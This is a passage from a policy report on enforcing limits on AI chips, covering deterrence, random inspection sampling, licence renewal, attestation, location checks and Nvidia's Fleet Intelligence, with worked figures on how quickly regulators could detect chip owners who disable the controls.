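A late response is more useful when the regulator can undo some of the damage. It can confiscate smuggled chips, take away the profits from unlicensed work, and bar a company from buying more hardware. Training a forbidden model is harder to undo because the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, are only a file. Shavit points out that once a forbidden training run has produced the weights, someone can copy them undetectably and run the model on consumer graphics cards. A court could order the company to delete the model, but no inspector could confirm that every copy was gone.

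How quickly a regulator must detect a violation of a training limit depends on the limit's purpose. If the aim is to stop one company from gaining an unfair lead, the regulator can still remedy a violation it catches a month after the run. If the aim is to prevent a dangerous model from existing, the regulator has to act before the run ends. In Shavit's worked examples, the goal is to catch a run within 30 days of its end, which is soon enough to prosecute but possibly far too late to stop the weights from leaving the data center.

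Containing the weights could extend the deadline for noticing a failure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes chips that keep a model encrypted so that only other chips with the same protection can decrypt it. A regulator would then have some time after training ends when the model could not easily be moved to unprotected chips. But if that protection depends on the same firmware as the licence check, one break could disable both.

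### Whether late detection still deters

A speed camera doesn't stop a speeding car. The fine arrives weeks later, and many drivers slow down anyway. By the same reasoning, a regulator could miss the deadline every time and still prevent most violations, as long as owners expected to be caught eventually and punished. An owner who cares only about money would obey if

p × F > G

where p is the chance of ever being caught, F is the penalty, and G is the gain from cheating. The detection lag doesn't appear in this condition at all. Shavit's monitoring scheme relies on similar reasoning, since it assumes a violator who will break the rules only if it can still appear to comply.

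Even a modest chance of being caught can deter cheating. In Gan's baseline example, which uses illustrative payoffs, a country gets 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 for being caught. A 32% chance of being caught is enough to make cheating no better than complying, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. The example supports relying on imperfect detection but not on late detection, because in the model a finding counts only if it comes before the cheating country has caught up. The official aim of nuclear safeguards, which Cochran quotes, is similarly to deter diversion "by the risk of early detection".

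Late detection deters only if the regulator can identify the violator. This is hard if its only evidence is a published exploit that any owner could have used. Even when a forbidden run is discovered, a cloud company and its customer may blame each other, and a government may deny knowing what a company on its territory did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a duty to report violations, so that a cloud company or government that should have noticed a violation but didn't report it comes under suspicion too.

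There must also be evidence that outlasts the lag. Chips that enforce rules without reporting create none unless someone designs them to. Shavit proposes that the firmware record a fingerprint of the model's weights at random moments and store it, on the chip if necessary, until an inspector collects it. This would work at an air-gapped site and requires no regular reports. But a break in the firmware could also turn off the recording, so Shavit relies on inspectors to find physical signs of tampering, which a software-only attack might not leave. Records kept elsewhere must also outlast the lag, and those of some BRICKSTORM victims did not.

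To deter cheating, the penalty has to exceed the gain by a margin that grows with the delay. In a hypothetical case where cheating is worth $1 billion and the chance of being caught is 40%, the penalty must be more than $2.5 billion. If the penalty comes five years later and the company discounts future money by 20% a year, it must be more than $6.2 billion. The prospect of punishment did not stop Volkswagen, perhaps because its engineers thought nobody would run the right test.

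No fine would deter some violators. A start-up can lose no more than it owns, and a state that expects a lasting military advantage may accept almost any sanction. The punisher must also be willing to carry out the threat. In Gan's model, a country that catches a cheat restarts its own programme only if the position it recovers is worth more than the extra cost and risk. In the example, the two values are 1.2 and 0.8, so it restarts. Sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them, and a government might hesitate to ruin an AI company that its economy or army depends on. Late punishment is most likely to deter a licensed company with a lot to lose and assets that a court can seize. The regulator would still have to meet the deadline against a smuggler or a rival state.

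## Random inspection of chips

Instead of waiting for a leak or a confession, a regulator can send inspectors to examine randomly chosen chips. Random inspection is the simplest form of hybrid check, which adds a limited outside test to silent enforcement. The chips still report nothing from day to day, and in a large fleet an inspector would never see most of them. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for AI agreements, of which seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections, which target a place that someone already suspects. According to Ansari, inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

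### What an inspector can learn from one chip

As Shavit describes it, an inspection starts with the chip's serial number. Makers often burn this into the chip, so an inspector can read it by eye or electronically. If it matches the regulator's list, the owner probably still has the right chip. But owners can fake serial numbers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests using the number as a first screen, then switching the chip on and having it sign a reply with its private key.

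The inspector can also read the rollback counter and compare the firmware with the maker's official release. Reading the stored firmware with separate equipment would be safer than relying on the chip's responses, which a class break may let the owner forge.

Shavit expects most physical attacks to damage the chip in ways that an owner could hardly hide from a later inspection, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. But some changes take a laboratory to find. In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, which deals with much simpler chips, Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) estimate that the most thorough methods, such as X-ray scans and taking a chip apart layer by layer, take days to weeks per device. Quick functional tests offer almost no protection against changes that leave a chip's normal behaviour intact. An inspectorate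 could therefore examine many chips lightly or a few thoroughly.

Some chips could keep a record for the inspector to collect. Shavit's chips would store fingerprints of the model's weights. Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that each chip log when it powers on and off, so that the owner has to explain any gap in which someone could have tampered with it. A chip that uses offline licences also keeps a small record of which ones it has used.

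The most direct check is to give the chip a job it should refuse, such as a computation after its licence has expired. If the chip does the work anyway, it isn't enforcing the rule, and the inspector doesn't need to know how the owner disabled it. But a chip can pass this test even if its owner is breaking the rule. If the owner forged licences with a stolen key, the licence check still works and will refuse an expired licence. Altered firmware could also enforce the rule only when it detects a test, much as Volkswagen's engine software limited emissions during tests. The closest an inspector could get to checking the chip's everyday use would be to compare how long it has run with the licences the regulator issued for it.

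The table matches each kind of cheating with the check most likely to reveal it. The pairings are inferred from how the designs work.

| What the owner did | Check most likely to reveal it | How an inspector could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded altered or flawed firmware | Firmware comparison, refusal test | The owner restores the proper version first |
| Forged licences with a stolen key | Comparing used licences with the regulator's list | The chip records too little about each licence |
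| Altered the hardware | Seals, laboratory examination | The inspector only glances at the casing |
| Put a replica in the chip's place | Signed reply from the chip while it is running | The inspector reads only the label |

### Catching a training run by sampling

Shavit's 2023 scheme relies on a large training run leaving these fingerprints on thousands of chips. Inspectors need to find only one of them. The owner must show which training run each fingerprint came from, and a fingerprint from a forbidden run proves the violation.

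The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds such proof is the share of the owner's chips that took part, multiplied by the chance that the chip saved a fingerprint at the right time. In Shavit's examples a chip saves one every ten days on average, so it has a 95% chance of saving at least one in 30 days. For a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need to check 60 chips a year from an owner with 100,000 H100s, or about 6,000 a year from a worldwide stock of 10 million. A run of about 10^25 operations uses fewer chips, and the figures rise to 771 and about 77,000. (These guarantees apply to a run that reaches twice the limit, since fingerprints from before the limit prove nothing.)

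If a class break turned off the recording, the inspector would have to treat missing fingerprints as evidence of tampering. At Shavit's rate, a chip that was still recording would go 30 days of training without a fingerprint about 5% of the time, and 60 days about 0.25% of the time. One empty record would justify a closer look, and several at the same site would be hard to explain by chance. An owner who could write false fingerprints could fill an empty record, but would then have to invent a training run to match them.

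Later proposals keep the sampling and add other kinds of inspection. Baker would have inspectors check that listed chips are where they should be, look for tampering, and search declared data centres for unlisted chips while someone watches the exits. Aarne and Petrie extend random visits to chip factories and the machines inside them. They would also thoroughly test about one in every 1,000 new devices, which gives a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised ones. Scher and Thiergart would start with a register and physical checks on a random sample of chips. They would add security cameras and perimeter controls if the visits were too infrequent to catch chips being moved.

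### How many chips to inspect

A simpler formula than Shavit's covers any disabled chip, whatever its owner is using it for. Let p be the share of the fleet that owners have disabled, and s the chance that inspecting a disabled chip reveals the fact. One random inspection then finds a disabled chip with probability ps and fails to with probability 1 − ps. The chance that n independent inspections all fail is (1 − ps)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

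1 − (1 − ps)^n

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ps)

Suppose that a fleet of 10 million chips includes 100,000 disabled ones, so p is 1%. If every inspection of a disabled chip reveals the problem (s = 1), n is 299. If only half do (s = 0.5), n is 598. The size of the fleet hardly matters. In a fleet of 100 million with a million disabled, n would still be 299 for s = 1.

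The required inspection rate depends heavily on the time available. Under the earlier assumptions, inspectors would have about 15 days to detect a violator with 100,000 H100s, so they would have to examine about 140 chips a week if s is 1 and 280 if s is 0.5. These rates assume immediate results. If travel and analysis took five of the 15 days, the lower rate would rise to about 210 a week. Inspectors would usually find a disabled chip before the deadline. At 140 inspections a week with s equal to 1, they would have an even chance of finding one within four days.

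No amount of inspection could stop a run on 100,000 current chips, because the run would end before the regulator could respond. Inspection could still lead to a prosecution, though.

If a random sample contains no compromised chips, the regulator has evidence that the rule still works, which the absence of reports does not provide. In the earlier example, with a 20% chance of a break each year, the chance that the rule still worked after three years without a reported break was 51%. If any break would spread to 100,000 chips, 299 clean inspections raise that chance to about 95%. If a break would reach only 1,000 chips, they raise it only to 52%.

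### Widespread and concentrated breaks

The fewer chips the owner disables, the more the regulator has to inspect. These figures are for a fleet of 10 million chips and 95% confidence.

| Disabled chips | Inspections if s = 1 | Inspections if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 29 | 59 |
| 100,000 | 299 | 598 |
| 10,000 | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 1,000 | 29,956 | 59,914 |

Random inspection would detect a published exploit almost immediately if a tenth of owners used it, but would probably miss a company that quietly unlocked 1,000 chips.

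A violator of a limit on training gains little by using fewer chips. With a tenth as many, it is a tenth as likely to turn up in each inspection but needs ten times as long to finish the run. To catch a violator with 10,000 H100s, the regulator needs 2,995 inspections but has 275 days to do them. That is 76 a week, fewer than for the larger violator. Shavit similarly calculated that using fewer chips over a longer period would improve a violator's chance of evading detection by less than 5%.

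Other rules lack this protection. Random sampling doesn't help against someone who wants to copy a powerful model out of its protected hardware because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, that person may need to compromise only one device.

Checking several chips per visit reduces travel, but it works less well when the disabled chips are concentrated at one site. Suppose inspectors make 30 visits, choosing each site with probability proportional to its size, and check ten chips each time. If 1% of the chips at every site are disabled, those 300 inspections have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the disabled chips instead fill a single site that holds 1% of the fleet, the inspectors will find them only if they visit that site, and 30 visits give a 26% chance of doing so. They would need 299 visits for a 95% chance. AI companies put their chips in very large clusters, so a secret training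 run is more likely to use disabled chips concentrated at one site than chips spread across many.

Sampling each large owner separately would let the regulator make more visits to companies it suspects. If a company has 500,000 chips and has disabled 100,000 of them, 14 inspections are enough for 95% confidence (with s equal to 1). Doing this for 20 such companies would take 280 inspections, about as many as sampling the whole fleet. Violators might pool chips from several companies, so Shavit proposes treating all owners as one and sampling the worldwide stock, which would take many more inspections.

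### Chips that are not on the list

The formula assumes that the regulator can draw from every chip in existence. Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of AI chips in 2024, when millions were already in use. Avellar and Grunewald note that US export records show how many chips companies have shipped over the years, not what is in a building today. ChinaTalk's *How to Enforce the Chip Ban* proposes that sellers register every controlled chip and report second-hand sales and any chips lost or destroyed. The Chip Security Act would allow the Commerce Department to keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, but Rehman objects that this is optional. Even a full record of exports would leave out chips that never left the United States.

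New chips are easier to register because they come from fewer than 20 factories. For older chips, Aarne and Petrie propose a census. They expect it to cover most of these chips because a few multinational companies own them. An owner could then try to get chips off the list by falsely reporting them as broken. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, suggests that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price so they can certify that the chips are destroyed.

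If half of the disabled chips are missing from the register, inspectors need about twice as many inspections to find one that is listed. If all of them are missing, no number of inspections is enough, and the regulator has to find the building that houses them. The draft treaty notes that a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city and gives off heat that satellites can detect, and raises the possibility of inspecting every aluminium smelter in case someone has converted one into a data centre. Scher and Thiergart think a search for buildings may work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but expect smaller sites to be too easy to hide.

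The nuclear record suggests that inspectors rarely find hidden sites on their own. Baker looked at four countries where the IAEA investigated sites that turned out to be secret nuclear facilities. In three of them (Syria, North Korea and Iran), the IAEA learned of the sites mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. In the fourth, Iraq, it had special powers after the Gulf War.

The choice of chips must also be random in practice. An owner who learns in advance which serial numbers will be inspected can avoid breaking the rules on those chips, so owners have a reason to steal or buy the list. An owner could also claim to have just shipped the selected chip to another site. Baker suggests a minimum holding period at each location to limit that excuse. Shavit would exempt some chips from monitoring, such as those used for education or non-AI science, but inspecting a sample of monitored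 chips cannot rule out a forbidden run on exempt ones.

### Announced and unannounced visits

The version of the Chip Security Act that Rehman criticises lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" among the ways to secure a chip. She accepts that "periodic" need not mean at regular intervals, but argues that the word does not guarantee surprise audits. Owners who know the date of an audit, she argues, can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. She notes that nuclear inspectors make surprise visits as well as scheduled ones.

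That phrase in the bill does not prevent the Commerce Department from requiring unannounced audits. Avellar and Grunewald would allow both announced and unannounced audits, depending on the risk and the company's record. However, their procedure begins with the company uploading its inventory, a map of its racks and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. Unless companies file those documents routinely, they will know from the request that an inspection is coming.

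People who know an inspection is coming may fake what the inspectors will see, as prosecutors allege in a recent criminal case. In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that three men set out thousands of dummy servers for an August 2025 audit by the server manufacturer, in place of real ones already sent to China. The group allegedly reused some of the dummies for a later Commerce Department inspection. Before that inspection, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates the Commerce inspection to December 2025. Avellar and Grunewald add that a defendant impersonated an assistant from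 the site's law firm. No court has ruled on these allegations.

Dummy servers take days or weeks to prepare, so a few hours' notice would have made this scheme much harder. Baker reports that the IAEA's stronger agreements cut the notice for some inspections from 24 hours to two, or less in exceptional circumstances.

A rule about use is harder to check than a rule about location, because an owner who disabled it with software may be able to restore the proper firmware in minutes. In Avellar and Grunewald's random return requests, the regulator names a chip by its serial number, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. This is a good test of location, since the owner would struggle to return a chip in time if it were secretly in another country. It is a weaker test of whether a rule on use still works, because the owner has a day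 or two to restore the firmware on the only chip that will be examined.

If owners restore nine out of ten disabled chips before an inspector tests them, s falls from 1 to 0.1, the required sample rises from 299 to 2,995 chips, and meeting the 15-day deadline takes about 1,400 inspections a week. If they restore every chip and the chips keep no record of the change, s is zero.

An inspector can make it harder to restore an altered chip before a test by naming the chip only after arriving, then watching it until the test is over. The owner would then have to restore every chip in the building and interrupt the forbidden run whenever an inspector arrived. A log that the owner cannot alter would be better still, because it would show what the chip did before the inspection. Shavit also anticipates that owners may install the required firmware just before an inspection, and suggests that chips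 may have to attest beforehand that they have it. This would require some of the reporting that these chips are meant to avoid.

### Cost and staff

Meeting the 15-day deadline year-round would take about 7,300 inspections if s is 1 and 14,600 if s is 0.5. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if owners bring them to a central place. At that rate, 8 to 15 inspectors would be enough. Shavit estimated that catching much smaller runs among 10 million faster chips would take 232,000 inspections a year and 232 inspectors. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

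If every inspection requires a separate trip, the programme becomes much larger. Assuming each inspector makes 90 site visits a year, it would need about 80 to 160 inspectors. The IAEA makes about 2,900 field inspections a year, so the chip programme would make two and a half to five times as many visits, though most would be much shorter than a nuclear inventory.

*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. It puts the cost at $2.5 million a year, which comes to about $3,000 a visit. At that price, 7,300 to 14,600 visits a year would cost $22 million to $44 million, less than 0.01% of the purchase price of 10 million chips. The real cost would probably be higher, because auditors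 looking for diversion mostly count servers, and testing firmware takes longer.

Inspections would also interrupt the owners' work very little. Baker assumes, in a deliberately pessimistic estimate, that examining one chip puts 100 out of use for a day. With 14,600 inspections, the fleet would then lose 0.04% of its computing time. If owners sent chips away for inspection instead, they would remove about 0.15% of the fleet each year. By comparison, Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 data-centre chips in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults.

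Finding trained people would be harder than finding the money. The nearest existing programme is run by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which checks how foreign buyers use controlled American goods of every kind. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported that BIS had 12 export control officers abroad and wanted 30. By the time of its 2027 budget request, it had 25 and wanted more than 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. If those 25 did nothing else, 280 inspections a week would mean about 11 each, in different buildings and often different countries. The bureau's enforcement agents are busy too, with an average of 26 cases and 19 leads each, as BIS (2025) told Congress. GAO, the congressional watchdog, found that the bureau's funded positions had grown from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024, but that it had no long-term plan for how many people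 it needed.

Avellar and Grunewald would therefore save site visits for high-risk exports and let private auditors accredited by BIS do much of the inspection work. No such accreditation system exists yet.

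## Expiring licences, attestation and reporting

Inspectors are scarce, so a regulator might prefer to collect a little data remotely. An owner might have to apply for a new licence every few weeks, a chip might have to respond to an occasional query, or software might report on the chip continuously. These checks need fewer people than site visits, but they reduce the owner's privacy, and a break that disables the rule may also disable the check.

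### When an owner stops applying

Licence renewal discloses the least. If an owner disables the licence check and stops applying for licences, the regulator can see that the chip should have used up its allowance by now, and can ask why the owner has not applied for another licence.

How soon a missing licence request reveals a break depends on the size of the licence. Petrie's example licence lasts about six days at full use, so a missing request would show within a week. A chip with little one-way storage might need five-week licences, and the next request would then fall due an average of two and a half weeks after a break. That is too late to stop a training run on 100,000 H100s, which the regulator has about 15 days to detect. Petrie also wants each chip to store several licences so that the owner's work isn't interrupted, but every spare licence would delay the warning.

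Most missing requests would have innocent causes. The table shows an illustrative month for a fleet of 10 million chips on monthly licences. In this example, the fleet stays the same size, chips last three years, 1% of them are switched off all month, and 0.45% fail each year, which is the rate in the study that Avellar and Grunewald cite.

| Why no request arrived | Chips in one month |
|---|---|
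| The owner retired the chip | 278,000 |
| The chip was switched off | 100,000 |
| The chip failed | 3,750 |
| The owner disabled the licence check and stopped applying | 10,000 |

Only about one in 39 missing requests is due to a disabled chip. The regulator could raise that share by requiring owners to say in advance which chips they are retiring, selling or switching off. If these notices covered 99% of the innocent cases, about 3,800 innocent cases would remain unexplained, and disabled chips would account for 72% of all unexplained cases.

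The owner of a disabled chip can file a false notice, but the regulator can check each excuse. If the chip was reported as sold, the buyer should soon apply for a licence with the same device number. If it was reported as scrapped, the regulator can ask for the remains. If it was reported as idle, it should still be in the building with its power off. A claim to have kept 10,000 expensive chips in storage for six months would be a good reason to inspect the company.

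A careful owner would avoid all this by continuing to apply for licences. Petrie expects owners to automate most of the paperwork, and a program that requests licences on a schedule would keep doing so after a break. In his main design, the application contains device numbers that the owner already has and needs nothing from the chip, so an owner could keep applying for a chip it had sold to a banned buyer a year earlier. In his fallback design, for chips without secure memory, the chip generates each request. If the chip also signed the request, an owner would find it much harder to fake, but renewal would then be a form of attestation, with the same weaknesses.

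Renewal also gives the regulator no warning of a secret break once it refuses a licence, which is the situation licensing exists for. While the regulator is willing to grant licences, an owner with a secret break loses nothing by continuing to request them. After a refusal, the regulator expects the requests to stop and the chips to halt. An owner who secretly keeps running the chips then looks the same as one who complies, so the regulator needs another way to find out whether the chips are still running.

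Missing renewals would be more useful against a careless break. If a faulty update left out the licence check, chips belonging to thousands of honest owners might stop asking for licences in the same week, and nobody would be trying to hide it. A published exploit would also reach some owners who forgot to keep up appearances. If each had a 10% chance of forgetting, the chance that at least one did would be 10% for a single owner, 65% for ten and 96% for thirty. (Petrie suggests that chip makers could distribute the licences from their own servers, in which case the regulator would need access to the maker's records to see any of this.)

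### Asking a chip what it is running

Attestation on request gets its answer from the chip instead of the owner. A typical exchange works like this:

1. The regulator picks a chip and sends it a challenge, which is a fresh random number.
2. The chip measures its firmware, meaning that it computes a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint and the challenge together with its private key.
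4. The regulator checks the signature, confirms that the challenge is the one it sent, and compares the fingerprint with that of the official release.

The challenge prevents an owner from recording a good reply and sending it again later. Intel, whose verification service can check Nvidia's chips, uses a 32-byte challenge. That allows 2^256 possible values, far too many for anyone to prepare replies in advance.

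The reply identifies the chip and its firmware, and contains nothing about the owner's work. Petrie would add the value of the rollback counter and some proof of which licences the chip has used. A regulator that learned of a flaw in one firmware version could then use the counter values to find out how many chips would still load that version. It could also check the licence numbers for licences it had never issued.

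Nvidia already runs a system of this kind, but makes the final comparison itself. According to Nvidia, its service compares the chip's signed measurements with reference values that the company creates when it builds the firmware, then returns a pass or a fail. A regulator using this service would have to trust those reference values. If an official release accidentally left out the licence check, every chip running it would still pass, because its measurements would match the reference values for that release.

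A random request once a month gives the regulator 12 brief looks at a chip each year. A constant signal would show when the owner switched the chip on, when it was busy and when it stopped. The monthly requests are nearly as good for catching a large break, provided that the owner can't forge the replies. If a fleet of 10 million chips includes 10,000 disabled ones, and every chip gets one request a month at an unpredictable time, a request reaches a disabled chip about every four minutes.

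The regulator could ask far less often than that. It needs 2,995 random requests for a 95% chance of reaching at least one of the 10,000, according to the sampling formula for inspections. At 3,000 requests a day, it would probably find one within a day, and the average chip would receive a request once in nine years, which is longer than most chips stay in use. This check gives the regulator more evidence relative to the information disclosed than any other check on silent enforcement.

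More frequent requests would make evasion harder, though. An owner might restart a disabled chip with the proper firmware before answering, just as it might before an inspection. The regulator can set a short deadline for replies, since a chip already running that firmware can answer while it works. It can also send requests often enough that restarts disrupt the owner's work. If every chip received a request each month, an owner using all 10,000 disabled chips for one training run would have to restart one of them every four minutes, and the run would probably make no progress. With 3,000 requests a day across the whole fleet, only about three a day would reach those chips, and the owner could cover the gaps with spares.

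Air-gapped sites are harder to check. Someone could carry the challenge in and the reply out, but the deadline would then have to be hours or days, which would give the owner time to restore the firmware.

### When the replies are false

All of this depends on the chip's private key and on the firmware that does the measuring. An owner who obtains the key can sign any false report the regulator would accept. A fresh challenge doesn't prevent this, because the owner can sign the new number too. An owner who controls the measuring firmware doesn't need the key, because the chip itself will sign a false measurement. In both cases the regulator receives a valid signature, the right challenge and the fingerprint of the official firmware.

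In 2025 academic researchers extracted attestation keys from widely used Intel and AMD server processors, and both companies replied that their protections were not designed to withstand such physical attacks. That limit is reasonable for a cloud customer worried about other customers or network intruders. It is much less reassuring for a rule on AI chips, because the party who might break the rule is the owner, who has physical access to the chip.

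These were general-purpose processors, not AI chips, but AI chips can depend on them. Intel explains that an Nvidia chip's protected mode relies on the protected mode of the general-purpose processor next to it, which establishes whether to trust the chip. A weakness in one company's product can therefore undermine a statement about another company's product.

An extracted key does less damage if it cannot be used to attest for other chips and the regulator addresses each chip by its unique identifier. The owner then has to repeat the physical attack on every chip it wants to hide.

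The private key can belong to a different component from the one that enforces the rule. Petrie quotes Nvidia's product brief for the H100, in which a separate device checks the chip's firmware before letting it start. If a device like that also did the measuring and signing, a flaw in the licence check alone would not give an owner control of the replies. The device would still not expose every such flaw, because an owner might find a way to switch off the licence check while the genuine firmware was running, and the measurement could still match.

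A chip using a licence forged with the regulator's stolen key still runs the official firmware, so attestation also does not detect the forgery unless the chip's reply includes the licence numbers.

### Checking where a chip is

A timed reply can also show roughly where a chip is. This discloses more than its firmware version, but still only at the moment of the request. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen assessed location checks in a 2026 report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Tavenner (2026) interviewed Feldgoise about the results for *Should We Track AI Chips?*.

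The CSET researchers wanted a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They looked at physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and several ways of locating a chip electronically. Only physical inspections and timed replies to trusted servers met all four criteria. The rest, including mail-in inspections, fell short on security. Mail-in inspections resemble the random return requests that Avellar and Grunewald propose.

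The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than location checks based on timed replies. That is a strong result for a rule about resale, but the simulation counted only diverted chips. An inspector can also test whether a chip still refuses to work without a licence, whereas a location check would always pass a chip in a permitted building, even if its licence check had been disabled.

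Feldgoise also says that timed replies have serious limitations. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's estimate that they are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so an error of 20 miles corresponds to a round-trip delay of only a third of a millisecond, which ordinary network equipment can easily add. The method also cannot show who is using a chip, so a company in a permitted country could rent it to a banned customer. A well-resourced owner might also make a chip appear to be somewhere else. A stolen attestation key would presumably make this easier, since the server uses the key to identify which chip has replied.

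AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues for using such checks anyway, because a small enforcement staff could use suspicious readings to decide where to look first. The amount of smuggling supports this argument. Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If a smuggled chip failed to respond to location requests, its last legal owner would have to explain why.

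### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence comes closest to continuous reporting on AI chips for a government's benefit. The owner installs a program, called an agent, on each server. The agent monitors each chip, including its power, temperature, clock speeds, utilisation, memory and errors (Nvidia 2026), as well as the server's processor, disks and network. By default it sends health data every minute, an inventory every hour and an attestation every 24 hours, according to Nvidia's *Configuration*. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system infers a chip's location from this data and from communication delays.

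In December 2025 Nvidia presented the service as optional software that customers would install to save energy and catch failing parts. It said its chips had no kill switches or tracking hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that Nvidia could not use the software to switch off a chip, even one it knew was smuggled.

Within a year, Nvidia moved towards requiring Fleet Intelligence for some customers. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region had to register with the service to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the service for all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It said the service would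 let customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that Bloomberg's reporters saw the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) quotes an American reseller with customers in Malaysia who called new US rules on remote access "another hurdle" but said he would gladly promise to install Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval.

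Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. The estimated number of chips smuggled into China over two years is more than four times that. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has given no total for its chips in use, so nobody can work out what share the tool covers. The company also hasn't explained when the requirement starts, which models it applies to, what happens to a cloud company that refuses, or whether the Bureau will receive data outside its audits.

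Attestation works only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 is one generation older than Blackwell, so Fleet Intelligence can report its temperature but cannot get signed proof of its firmware.

### How much an owner can change

Nvidia designed Fleet Intelligence for owners who want to monitor their own machines, and it gives them control over almost everything. Owners can reduce the frequency of health data from once a minute to once a day, leave out parts of the data, or turn attestation off. Nvidia's *Usage* documents a command that stops a server from reporting altogether, and recommends it for retiring a machine or troubleshooting. An offline mode writes the data to files for sites without a network connection, but the owner would have those files before any auditor did. The November announcement does not specify whether companies that must use the tool will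 keep these options.

An owner could also alter the data. According to Nvidia, the chip signs its firmware measurements, but the usage and power figures come from software on the owner's server. Nvidia publishes this software's source code so that customers can see what it collects, but a customer could also use the code to write a modified version. Nvidia will sign an inventory report on request, but the signature shows only that the report came from Nvidia's service, not that the data sent to the service was true. CSET's researchers included inventory software among the methods they found insufficiently secure.

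Honest reports can be wrong too. The release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* list fixes for one chip model that reported duplicate serial numbers, and for chips that the system listed as working despite certain errors. In another case, a server failed to send its first inventory because one of its chips was not visible. These problems are unsurprising in new software, but an auditor could have mistaken the duplicate serial numbers or the missing inventory for evidence of smuggling.

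The system does show when each machine was last seen and whether the agent is running. A regulator with access to this data would notice within minutes if a server stopped reporting. As with a missing licence request, it would then have to work out whether the cause was a network fault, a repair or a crime.

For a rule on use, the most valuable part of this data would be the record of how long each chip has worked. The regulator could compare this record with the licences it has issued, without sending an inspector. If a chip has worked for 30 days on a six-day licence, the rule has failed on that chip. But the comparison is of little use if the chip's owner can edit the record.

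### What faster news is worth

Reporting every minute produces 525,600 snapshots of a chip each year, compared with 12 from monthly attestation, so the owner gives up far more privacy. O'Gara and colleagues want rules about who may see such data and how they may use it.

The regulator gains little time in exchange. Reporting every minute instead of daily cuts the detection lag by less than a day, while confirmation and response together take 14 days under the earlier assumptions.

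More reports also mean more false alarms, which slow confirmation. If one report in a thousand is wrong, daily reports from 10 million chips produce 10,000 false alarms a day, while random attestation of 3,000 chips a day produces three.

Continuous reporting is therefore easiest to justify for an emergency halt, where hours matter, or for owners the regulator already suspects. For most other owners, random attestation would reveal a break almost as soon, as long as the signing key is safe and sits in a component that a break in the licence check does not compromise.

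The table compares the checks for a fleet of 10 million chips of which owners have disabled 100,000. The lags are illustrative. For attestation and inspection, which both rely on sampling, the lag is the time needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one disabled chip. The last column is inferred from how the designs work.

| Check | What it discloses | Best detection lag | Breaks that defeat it along with the rule |
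|---|---|---|---|
| Licence renewal | Which chips exist, who claims to own them, roughly how much they run | About 6 days with Petrie's example licence | Any break, if the owner keeps applying |
| Random attestation, 3,000 requests a day | The chip's identity and firmware at the moment of the request | 2 to 3 hours | A stolen attestation key, control of the measuring firmware, a faulty official release; forged licences, unless the reply lists them |
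| Location check by timed reply | Location to within about 20 miles at the moment of the request | Hours, but only for chips that have moved | A stolen attestation key; any break on a chip that stays where it should be |
| Continuous reporting | Use, power, errors and location throughout the day | Minutes | Any break, if the owner also alters the reporting software |
| Random inspection, 140 chips a week | Whatever the inspector sees at the site that day | About 15 days | Any software break that the owner can reverse before the test |

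## Finding flaws early and restoring enforcement

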